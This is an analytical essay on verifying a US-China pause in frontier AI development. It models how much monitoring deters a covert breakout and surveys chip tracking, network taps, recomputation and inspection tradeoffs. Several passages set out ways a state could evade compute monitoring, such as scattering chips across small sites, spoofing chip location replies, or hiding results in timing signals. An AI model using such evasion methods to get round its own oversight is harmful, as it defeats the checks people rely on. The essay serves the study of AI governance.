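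To turn this into an amount of monitoring, let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of a breakout while one was under way. The chance that they find nothing in a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if e^(−mw) × (T − R) is no more than C − R, which means that

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

The logarithm here is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan starts with a window of 12 months, so deterrence needs a detection rate of 0.0319 a month. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, but the 32% chance that they find it within the window is enough to deter cheating. Halving the window doubles the detection rate needed, because the window is in the denominator.

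### The most that each side will pay

Monitoring also has to satisfy the participation condition. An agreement that both sides keep is worth C − R, or 1.5, more to each than a race. If monitoring costs more than that, a country does better to refuse. With a unit cost of 27, the most that either will pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. (The 27 is another illustrative number. It means that each country pays 0.27 for every hundredth of a finding per month.)

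Monitoring at the 0.0319 needed for deterrence is below this ceiling and costs each side 0.86. The agreement is then worth 1.64 to each side, compared with 1.0 for racing, so both have reason to sign. At a unit cost above 47, even the least monitoring that deters would cost more than each side gains from the agreement.

Monitoring that passes both tests turns the game into a stag hunt, in which cooperation is possible but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. At exactly 0.0319 findings a month, keeping the agreement and cheating are equally good if the rival is certain to comply, so the slightest doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. With Gan's payoffs, if monitoring rises to 0.045 findings a month, each side needs to be only about 52% sure that the other will comply. But that much monitoring uses up 1.2 of the 1.5 that the agreement is worth, so governments that distrust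 each other may need nearly all the monitoring they are willing to accept.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the harm that being inspected could do to a country's security. At the start of the pause, each country has 0.64 left after covering the least monitoring that deters a breakout. A country would not sign if inspection exposed secrets worth more to it than that. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both sides see it. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and a government might restart a race over one.

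### Why a 32% chance may not satisfy a government

If the chance of timely detection is 32%, an attempted breakout would succeed 68% of the time. In the model this does no harm, because a country that would gain nothing by cheating has no reason to try. But a real government has to consider that it may have misjudged its rival. If the rival values a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, cheating is worth 3.05 to it, well above the 2.5 it gets from keeping the agreement, so it cheats. The country that kept the agreement can then expect about 0.73, less than it would have got from racing all along.

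Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Some IAEA officials wanted a single detection probability that would deter states with quite different incentives. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the statistician Carl Bennett replied that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

American arms negotiators set themselves a more demanding standard. In the 1980s Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Monitoring that misses two breakouts in three would fall far short of this. Nitze's standard was easier to meet for missiles than it would be for AI, because a few hidden missiles made little difference, while one hidden AI project might decide the contest. Under the START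 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, both sides were to keep large forces that could retaliate, so only large-scale cheating would have mattered, and inspectors could easily have detected it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying START*.

Gan gives a formula for governments that want more than deterrence. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below β, monitoring must be at least ln(1/β)/w, where w is the detection window in months. With a 12-month window, an even chance of catching a breakout requires 0.0578 findings a month, slightly more than either side would pay for. Catching nine breakouts in ten requires 0.192, which costs each side about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The unit cost would have to fall from 27 to below 8 for both governments to accept that much monitoring. Deterring a rival with known motives therefore costs much less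 than guarding against one with unknown motives, and the United States and China are surely closer to the second case.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The 12-month window is twice the follower's six-month lag. Gan explains the difference by splitting the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning what it learns from work done at the frontier. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower nears a leader that has stopped. Closing the last of the gap therefore depends on the follower's own research.

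In a simplified version with constant research speed, u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The follower's catch-up time is its lag multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. At u = 3.9 the multiplier is 2, so a six-month lag gives a window of 12 months. Gan inferred the amount of diffusion, rather than measuring it, from the AI Futures Project's judgments of the lag and the catch-up time. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group. In the full model, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

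A pause stops capabilities from advancing, but both countries can keep buying chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out in month 12 therefore has twice the research capacity it would have had on the first day, and the same gap to close. It catches up sooner, but not in half the time, because more chips don't speed up diffusion.

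At each review of the agreement, the two countries would have to pay for monitoring that matches the window at that date:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost to each side | Value of the agreement after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
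| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the agreement is worth less than the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither government would pay them enough to do it. The agreement's value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Comparing the two countries' AI systems would give no warning of this, because the gap between them has not changed.

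If monitoring costs half as much, the shortest workable window is 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that date a breakout would not have time to succeed before the pause ended on schedule, so Gan's game stops applying. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window would have to be at least 13.8 months, and the agreement never starts. Slow decisions bring the last workable date forward. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after an alarm, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. It also moves to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, has a pause of five years.

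A treaty with a fixed detection deadline could fail even if inspectors met the deadline. Suppose they promise to find any breakout within a year, roughly the window at the start of the pause. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 catches up 8.6 months later. If inspectors find the project after ten months, they have met their deadline, but the follower is already ahead. The deadline would have to get shorter as the pause went on.

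The parties could also limit the growth of compute, which Gan treats as outside the agreement. In his equations, the window would stay the same length throughout the pause if neither country's compute grew. Better methods might still shorten the window in practice, but a cap on compute would address the cause of the shrinking, while better inspection only compensates for it.

The dates also depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. The 10%, 20% and 40% risks in the example are milder than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development. There, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a 36-month pause that both sides keep carries a 2.3% risk. With those figures, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. In a less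 dangerous scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement is worth less to both sides and lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. But in his simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and goes unnoticed for all 36 months, the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is worth having, perhaps because a country could use it to attack its rival's computer networks. If the only benefit comes from building that AI first, the follower in this example has little reason to break out, and the leader needs to worry less about catching it.

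### Less time between near-equals

The follower in the main example is weak at research. At the same level of capability, its own research is 13% as fast as the leader's, about the speed it could reach with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Most of its progress comes from diffusion, so it closes the last part of the gap slowly. China's leading developers, some of which train flagship models on Chinese chips, can probably do more than this on their own.

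Gan tests stronger followers while keeping the lag at six months. If diffusion provides 61% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the window at the start is 9.1 months and the agreement lasts until month 8.0. At 41%, the window is 7.6 months and the agreement lasts until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no help from diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would accept, so the agreement never starts.

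Halving the cost of monitoring would let these two rivals begin an agreement, since a window of 3.45 months would be enough. But by Gan's formula, the window would shrink to that minimum after about five months. Between near-equals, an agreement depends on cheaper monitoring and may not last long even with it.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and monitoring could not prevent that. The window then has to depend on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement never starts. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8. Nobody knows which figure is closest, and governments that feared the worst would assume a small lead was enough.

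In Aarne and Petrie's model, evenly matched rivals looked like the better candidates for an agreement, because a country far ahead may refuse to sign. But in Gan's model, evenly matched rivals have the least time to catch each other cheating. If a country far ahead did join, its lead would give it more time to respond to cheating.

The last workable date also depends on the share of control each side expects. If the leader expects 55% instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to break out, so the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expects 60%, the date is month 2.9. If the follower expects 55%, it is month 25.7. An agreement that locks in the leader's advantage would therefore need more monitoring of the country behind, even if that country's technology were no better.

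### Safety research as a treaty term

An agreement can also last longer if it becomes more valuable to both sides. Gan proposes that the two countries promise to do the same safety research during the pause, and that inspectors check both the research and the pause. In the main simulation, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learned as fast as the leader, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%, a 32% cut based on unrounded figures.

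To estimate the benefit, Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk. The risk when both pause falls to 6.8%, and C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side then gains less by cheating and will pay more to prevent it. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Each further percentage-point cut in the risk adds about two months. Checking the safety research would cost something, but the agreement still lasts longer than before if the unit cost of monitoring stays below 34.2, 27% above the original figure.

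The result depends on Gan's assumption that matched research reduces the danger only while both countries comply. In the model, the follower returns to its own safety programme after a breakout, and the risks of a breakout or a race are the same as they would have been without the matched research. This assumption seems doubtful, because a country that cheats in month 20 keeps 20 months of shared safety knowledge, which makes the breakout less dangerous and so more attractive.

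The effect could be large. In the extreme case where all three risks in the game fell by 32%, C would still be 2.6, but T would rise to about 3.5 and R to about 1.4. The shortest workable window would then be 12.6 months, longer than the follower's window ever is, so matched safety research would make the agreement impossible to keep. The true effect is probably between this and Gan's result, since only part of the knowledge would carry over to a rushed secret project.

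Negotiators could make an agreement more likely to hold by choosing safety work whose benefits a country would lose if it cheated. Joint testing centres and shared teams for handling accidents would stop helping a country as soon as the other side withdrew. Published methods for controlling AI would not create this incentive, because they would help a country whether or not it kept its promise.

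## What inspectors can check, and how much could stay hidden

In Gan's model, inspectors find proof of a breakout at some average monthly rate, but the model doesn't cover how they would find it. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't count trained AI models or new training methods with much confidence, because a trained model fits on a few disks and a new method might fit in a ten-page paper. For this reason, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as the most checkable input to AI.

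*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared models came from the training it describes, that those models have the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres were used for nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence with little preparation. The chip features, taps and sensors still need years of work before they could withstand a government's determined efforts to evade them.

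### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to count where they are made, because only a few factories can make them. Auditors could compare the silicon that enters a factory with the finished chips that leave it, and both with customers' receipts. These records already exist, so auditors would need permission more than new technology. They could also check parts such as high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. This memory is so scarce that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used its supply to estimate that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A state might hide production by overstating how many chips came out defective, or by running an undeclared factory.

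Chips can also go missing after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. In customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A mismatch like this suggests smuggling, but inspectors can't use it to find the chips. Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists have noticed only a quarter of the smuggling.

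The next check is a visit to the declared data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin at once if governments allowed it. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a short list of owners would cover most of the chips.

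China already publishes a figure for its total AI computing capacity. Its industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) at the end of June 2026 and 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. The total equals about 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips if the ministry was counting 16-bit arithmetic, but only 1.1 million if it was counting the faster 8-bit kind, so negotiators would first have to agree on which kind to count.

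Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by having servers around the world send it messages and time its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could use another machine to reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this.

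States can use satellites to look for undeclared sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, combined satellite images with Huawei's own documents to study a campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that the campus could supply its AI equipment with up to 286 megawatts and had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need, and puts such techniques in a separate category because one state can use them without the other's consent.

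Satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing, and a state with something to hide would probably avoid building a new campus. It could use many small sites, or buildings that already draw a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends using satellite images alongside other tools.

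### What the chips are doing

Inspectors also need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are used for. A data centre with 100,000 chips running constantly provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the first section would need about 83 million chip-hours. If the operator can account for 95% of the monthly total, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, and a secret run of that size would take 23 months. At 99%, it would take nearly ten years. Ten such data centres working together, each with 5% unexplained, would need ten weeks, so the accounting has to cover every data centre in the country.

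An operator could lie about what its chips are doing, but inspectors have several ways to check. The least intrusive is to measure electricity use, heat or other physical signs from outside the chips and compare them with what the declared work should produce. A state could make forbidden work resemble permitted work, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell the two apart from power readings alone. Engineers would still have to design suitable sensors and learn to predict how much power a given job should use.

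*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a proposal from Oxford, would put network taps, devices that record traffic, on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, while the operator would keep the data itself. An auditor could later demand any part of the data, check it against the hash, and have a secure facility test whether it came from permitted work. A state might try to smuggle results out in the timing of messages or in faint electrical signals, so the proposal adds a gateway device to remove these hidden signals.

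Network taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The cables between chips inside the data centre carry far more traffic, and Cankaya expects that taps there would have to be introduced in stages.

Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If 1% of the jobs in the accounts are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the accounts list ten thousand jobs or ten billion. The inspectors' own computers can therefore be much smaller than the data centre. But the inspectors need access to the code and data, in a facility secure enough that neither leaks. The same calculation can give slightly different answers on different runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a mismatch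 comes from this variation or from a false declaration. A state could also submit code or data designed to pass the test while concealing its real purpose. Baker and colleagues list better tests for this kind of deception among the open research problems.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design that combines taps with re-running. The taps record evidence, and computers with no outside connection check random samples of it. This design would avoid one of the main obstacles to earlier ones, the need for the two sides to agree on a chip that both trust.

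A cruder method is to restrict what the chips can do rather than check what they did. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A slow connection is enough for running a chatbot, because a written answer is only a few kilobytes. To train a model together, however, many groups would have to exchange adjustments to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, these could fill a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The limit would be less effective against training methods that send adjustments rarely or in compressed form, and researchers are improving those methods.

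The chips could also record their own work. Some already have security features that check which software starts up and shield data from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues think that better versions could give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, but that insecure chips might have to be replaced first.

None of this is ready to support a treaty, though parts of it are being built and tested. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. A startup called Lucid Computing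 has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. This trial is the more informative of the two because that team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's article gives no detection rates for either project. Success on a rack also wouldn't show that the tools work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, where a government is trying to cheat.

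### Whistleblowers and spies

Taps and sensors in a declared data centre can't observe chips in an undeclared one. To find those, inspectors would depend on production records, satellites and people. A secret project needs engineers, electricians, managers and guards, any of whom might talk. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues write that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. To reduce the risk of exposure, a state could keep the group small, choose people it trusts and threaten their families.

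Interviews would let inspectors compare what different employees say about the same work, although well-prepared staff might all give the same false account. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit agents and break into computers without the other country's permission. But their evidence is hard to use, because a government that publishes it may reveal how it was obtained, and other countries may not believe a government that won't say where its evidence came from.

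Several weak detection methods can still deter cheating when combined. Six independent methods, each with a 7% chance of detecting a breakout in time, would together have a 35% chance, just above the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's main example. But the methods would not fail independently, because a state could escape several at once by moving its project to an undeclared site. Adding more devices to the declared sites would do little to prevent this.

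### Whitesites and the missing 1.5%

Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who wrote parts of the plan, estimates that the monitoring equipment for these "whitesites" would take one or two years to prepare.

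The post gives 98.5% as the share of existing chips that the two governments could find, then states that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips in whitesites. These claims differ because the missing 1.5% of the world's chips could all be in China, where they would make up a much larger share of the country's total. The figure probably refers to the world's chips, since the tracing would be worldwide, but applying it to China's chips is a useful place to start.

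Analysts usually convert chips of different kinds into the number of H100s with the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up four sources in April 2026: about 460,000 H100-equivalents imported legally, 450,000 smuggled in, 900,000 from Chinese chip designers and a little over a million that Chinese companies rented abroad. The total was 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the work that Chinese AI companies were doing and got almost the same number. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

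Using the newest figure, we get 1.5% of 4.6 million chips, or 69,000. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the first section, together they perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ a day. Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so the table gives three sizes. The closest to the frontier in late 2026 is probably 10²⁷ operations.

| Covert compute | Chips | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁸ operations |
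|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 69,000 | 50 days | 14 months | 11.5 years |
| The same, plus a tenth of the smuggled chips | 135,000 | 26 days | 7 months | 5.9 years |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 300,000 | 12 days | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| All the smuggled chips | 660,000 | 5 days | 6 weeks | 1.2 years |

The number of smuggled chips in the table comes from Epoch AI's central estimate for the period up to the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk cites the world total of 20 million. Epoch's estimate of what a national AI project could achieve assumed that each chip would do about three times as much work, which would cut every time in the table by about two thirds.

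Smuggling matters so much because outsiders know so little about it. Epoch's 90% range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a spread 19 times the 69,000 chips that the plan would allow to go missing. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres and company records could narrow that range a great deal, but nobody could use today's public information to certify that 98.5% of chips are accounted for.

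Together, these times and Gan's detection rates imply a limit on China's covert compute. Suppose a covert run of 10²⁷ operations would give China a decisive lead, so the response window is the time that run takes. In Gan's main example, the window must be at least 6.9 months, so the agreement would hold only if China's covert compute stayed below about 138,000 chips, or 3% of its total. Gan's costs are invented, so the 3% figure can't guide a treaty. But the example suggests that finding more of the chips at the start can make up for weaker detection later.

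Allowing each country the same percentage of missing chips would also favour the country with more chips. If the 71% share applies to that total of 20 million, the five largest American owners held about 14 million H100-equivalents. 1.5% of this is 213,000, three times China's hidden stock. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for a limit on the number of missing chips instead of the percentage.

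Better algorithms would help a covert project more than almost anything else. Suppose that new methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A project with 69,000 chips that starts training today and never updates its methods would take 11.5 years to match a run of 10²⁸ operations. If it waits 2.3 years and then trains with the methods of that time, it finishes 3.2 years from today. The wait is also hard to detect, since the chips can sit unplugged in a warehouse. Plan A makes AI research public so that everyone can judge its risks, but covert projects could read it too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes the plan's description of one breakthrough as a potential "huge gift" to them.

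Spreading the work over many sites would make the project harder to find but slower. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could take part in one large run. Fourteen such sites would hold the 69,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, each site would draw about 7 megawatts, and a satellite analyst could easily mistake it for an ordinary factory. If the slow links between sites halved the speed, the 14-month run would take 28 months.

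Nobody has yet shown that decentralised training works at frontier scale. The largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of that scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The same post cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, far too many to use in secret.

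A hidden stock of chips also loses value over time. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, a stock that began as 1.5% of the total would be 0.14% after two years. The Institute for Progress found that older chips have stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so a covert project would also need replacements, which would be hard to get under joint control of the factories. Falling behind the rest of the world matters most if the aim is to win a race, and less if the danger lies in reaching some fixed level of ability, because the hidden chips can still do as much work as before.

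Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. That is much longer than most of the times in the table because a developer needs chips for experiments, failed runs and the AI systems that do the research, as well as for a single successful run. The estimate assumes slow progress in algorithms and an accurate first count. If either assumption is wrong, the project could need only a few years.

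### Which limits are easiest to verify

A cap on the number of chips is the easiest limit to verify. A ban on very large training runs is harder, because a state has to show what its chips were doing as well as where they were. The methods above could still verify such a ban, because a very large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Scher and Thiergart consider even this ban difficult to verify against a determined state, but they think inspectors with enough physical access could make up for missing technology.

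To check a rule on what a model can do, such as a ban on releasing one that can help make biological weapons, inspectors need reliable tests as well as honest access to the model. Special hardware could prove that the tested model is the one in use, but not that the test measures the danger, and the science of testing is young. Baker and colleagues say this problem applies to every technical rule, because a state might comply perfectly with a rule that does little to reduce the risk.

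Inspectors would miss most smaller activities. The six layers apply to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but a few hundred chips can run an existing model or adapt it to a new purpose. To watch every cluster of that size, inspectors would have to monitor universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

Algorithmic research is even harder to check, because people can develop ideas without a data centre, and experiments that use few chips look much like ordinary computing. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one critic argued that researchers who remained free to publish would probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would no longer help. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, limits on chips also slow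 research, but neither comment shows how much could be done with a small hidden cluster. A rule that allowed chips to run models but not train them would not stop AI agents from doing research, since they can do it without changing their own parameters.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) counts mobile devices such as weapons among the hardest things to verify. A drone carries its own small processor and may never connect to a data centre, and the army that owns it will not want foreigners to examine it. This makes the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions hard to verify. Even an inspector allowed to take a drone apart could confirm only that its current software waits for a person's approval, and the army could replace that software the next day.

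## Who gets access, and what inspection reveals

An army might refuse to let foreigners take its drones apart even if every drone obeyed the rules, because the inspectors could also learn how to jam them. Political scientists call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and it arises whenever a state can prove its compliance only by showing a rival things that the agreement does not cover. Gan's model included a cost of monitoring but left out this kind of harm, which could easily exceed what a state spends on inspectors and their equipment.

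### Why arms control is rare

Two states that arm against each other often end up much poorer and no safer. They could save the money by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each state fears secret cheating, is incomplete. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and the inspectors would cost far less than the weapons.

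In one model, a state can arm in secret while its rival watches, and the rival may respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. If the state opens its territory to inspectors, the rival is more likely to catch it cheating, but also learns things that would help in a conflict. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

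Gan's invented payoffs can illustrate this if we leave out the cost of monitoring. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each side, a race is worth 1.0, and a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout. Suppose that every ten percentage points of detection also give the inspecting state secrets worth 0.3 to it in a race. Above 50% detection, the secrets are worth more than the 1.5 it would lose by leaving the agreement, so it would rather race. Any level between 32% and 50% would therefore work. If every ten points gave away secrets worth 0.6, the upper limit would fall to 25%, below the 32% needed for deterrence, and no level of inspection would be acceptable to both sides.

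If inspection revealed nothing a rival could exploit, two states in this model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, neither would be in a worse military position than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming. This result assumes that conflict destroys value, which an agreement can save and divide between the states. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, by contrast, rivals who value victory highly enough will race however harmless the inspections are.

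Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of rivalry that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites run by the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded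 in 2003. If China closed a data centre to inspectors, the United States would likewise have to judge whether China was hiding a violation or protecting other secrets.

A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Limits on large warships needed no inspectors, since battleships took years to build in the open, where spies could easily follow their progress. The great powers therefore agreed to limit their battleships, but not their aircraft or armies.

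In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, but then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors more limited access, to one production facility. A sensor there showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the arrangement good enough.

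These cases show that governments took the tradeoff seriously and that agreements became possible when it eased. They are weaker evidence of how often fears about inspection were justified. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals had resisted inspection mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. An AI company that cites national security to keep inspectors out might also have other reasons.

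### Why AI is a hard case

The severity of the tradeoff depends heavily on how easily an inspector can tell a technology's forbidden uses from its permitted ones, and on how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is in wide use, a close look at one use reveals a good deal about others.

| Technology | Telling forbidden from permitted | Range of uses | What happened |
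|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Easy | Narrow | The superpowers agreed limits and checked them by satellite |
| Large warships in the 1920s | Easy | Wide | The naval powers agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence |
| Nuclear material | Hard | Narrow | Most states let inspectors into their nuclear plants |
| Anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s | Hard | Wide | Several rounds of talks failed |

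A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. Verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons would also have required close inspection, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s the American and Soviet armed forces relied on satellites for navigation, intelligence and targeting, and the US government decided that inspections would reveal too much.

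AI looks most like the anti-satellite case, since hospitals and spy agencies use the same chips. But how much an inspection reveals depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors can verify a cap on the number of chips by counting them, which reveals little about how anyone uses them, whereas a rule about what the chips compute requires some way of checking code and data. Harack and colleagues also object that earlier studies that judged AI verification politically infeasible did not examine technologies that can check a computation while keeping its contents private.

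### What a data centre gives away

An inspector who only walked through a data centre would learn little beyond the building's layout, the number and type of machines, and how they are connected. Harack and colleagues therefore expect physical inspections to be easier to accept than the missile inspections of the 1980s. The risk of revealing secrets grows when inspectors can see what is on the machines.

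The most valuable files are a trained model's parameters, usually called its weights. A rival that stole them could use the model without doing the research, and could strip out its safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. At two bytes each, 1 trillion parameters would fill two terabytes. Nobody could memorise that much data, but a connection of one gigabit a second could carry it out of the building in about four and a half hours. Inspectors could do much of their work without such a connection, so the host can guard against such theft by controlling what they plug in.

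Training methods are harder to protect, because an experienced engineer might remember a good idea after reading a page of code, and wiping the computer's memory after the inspection wouldn't make the engineer forget it. Records of experiments would also be valuable to a rival, especially records of failures, which it could then avoid repeating.

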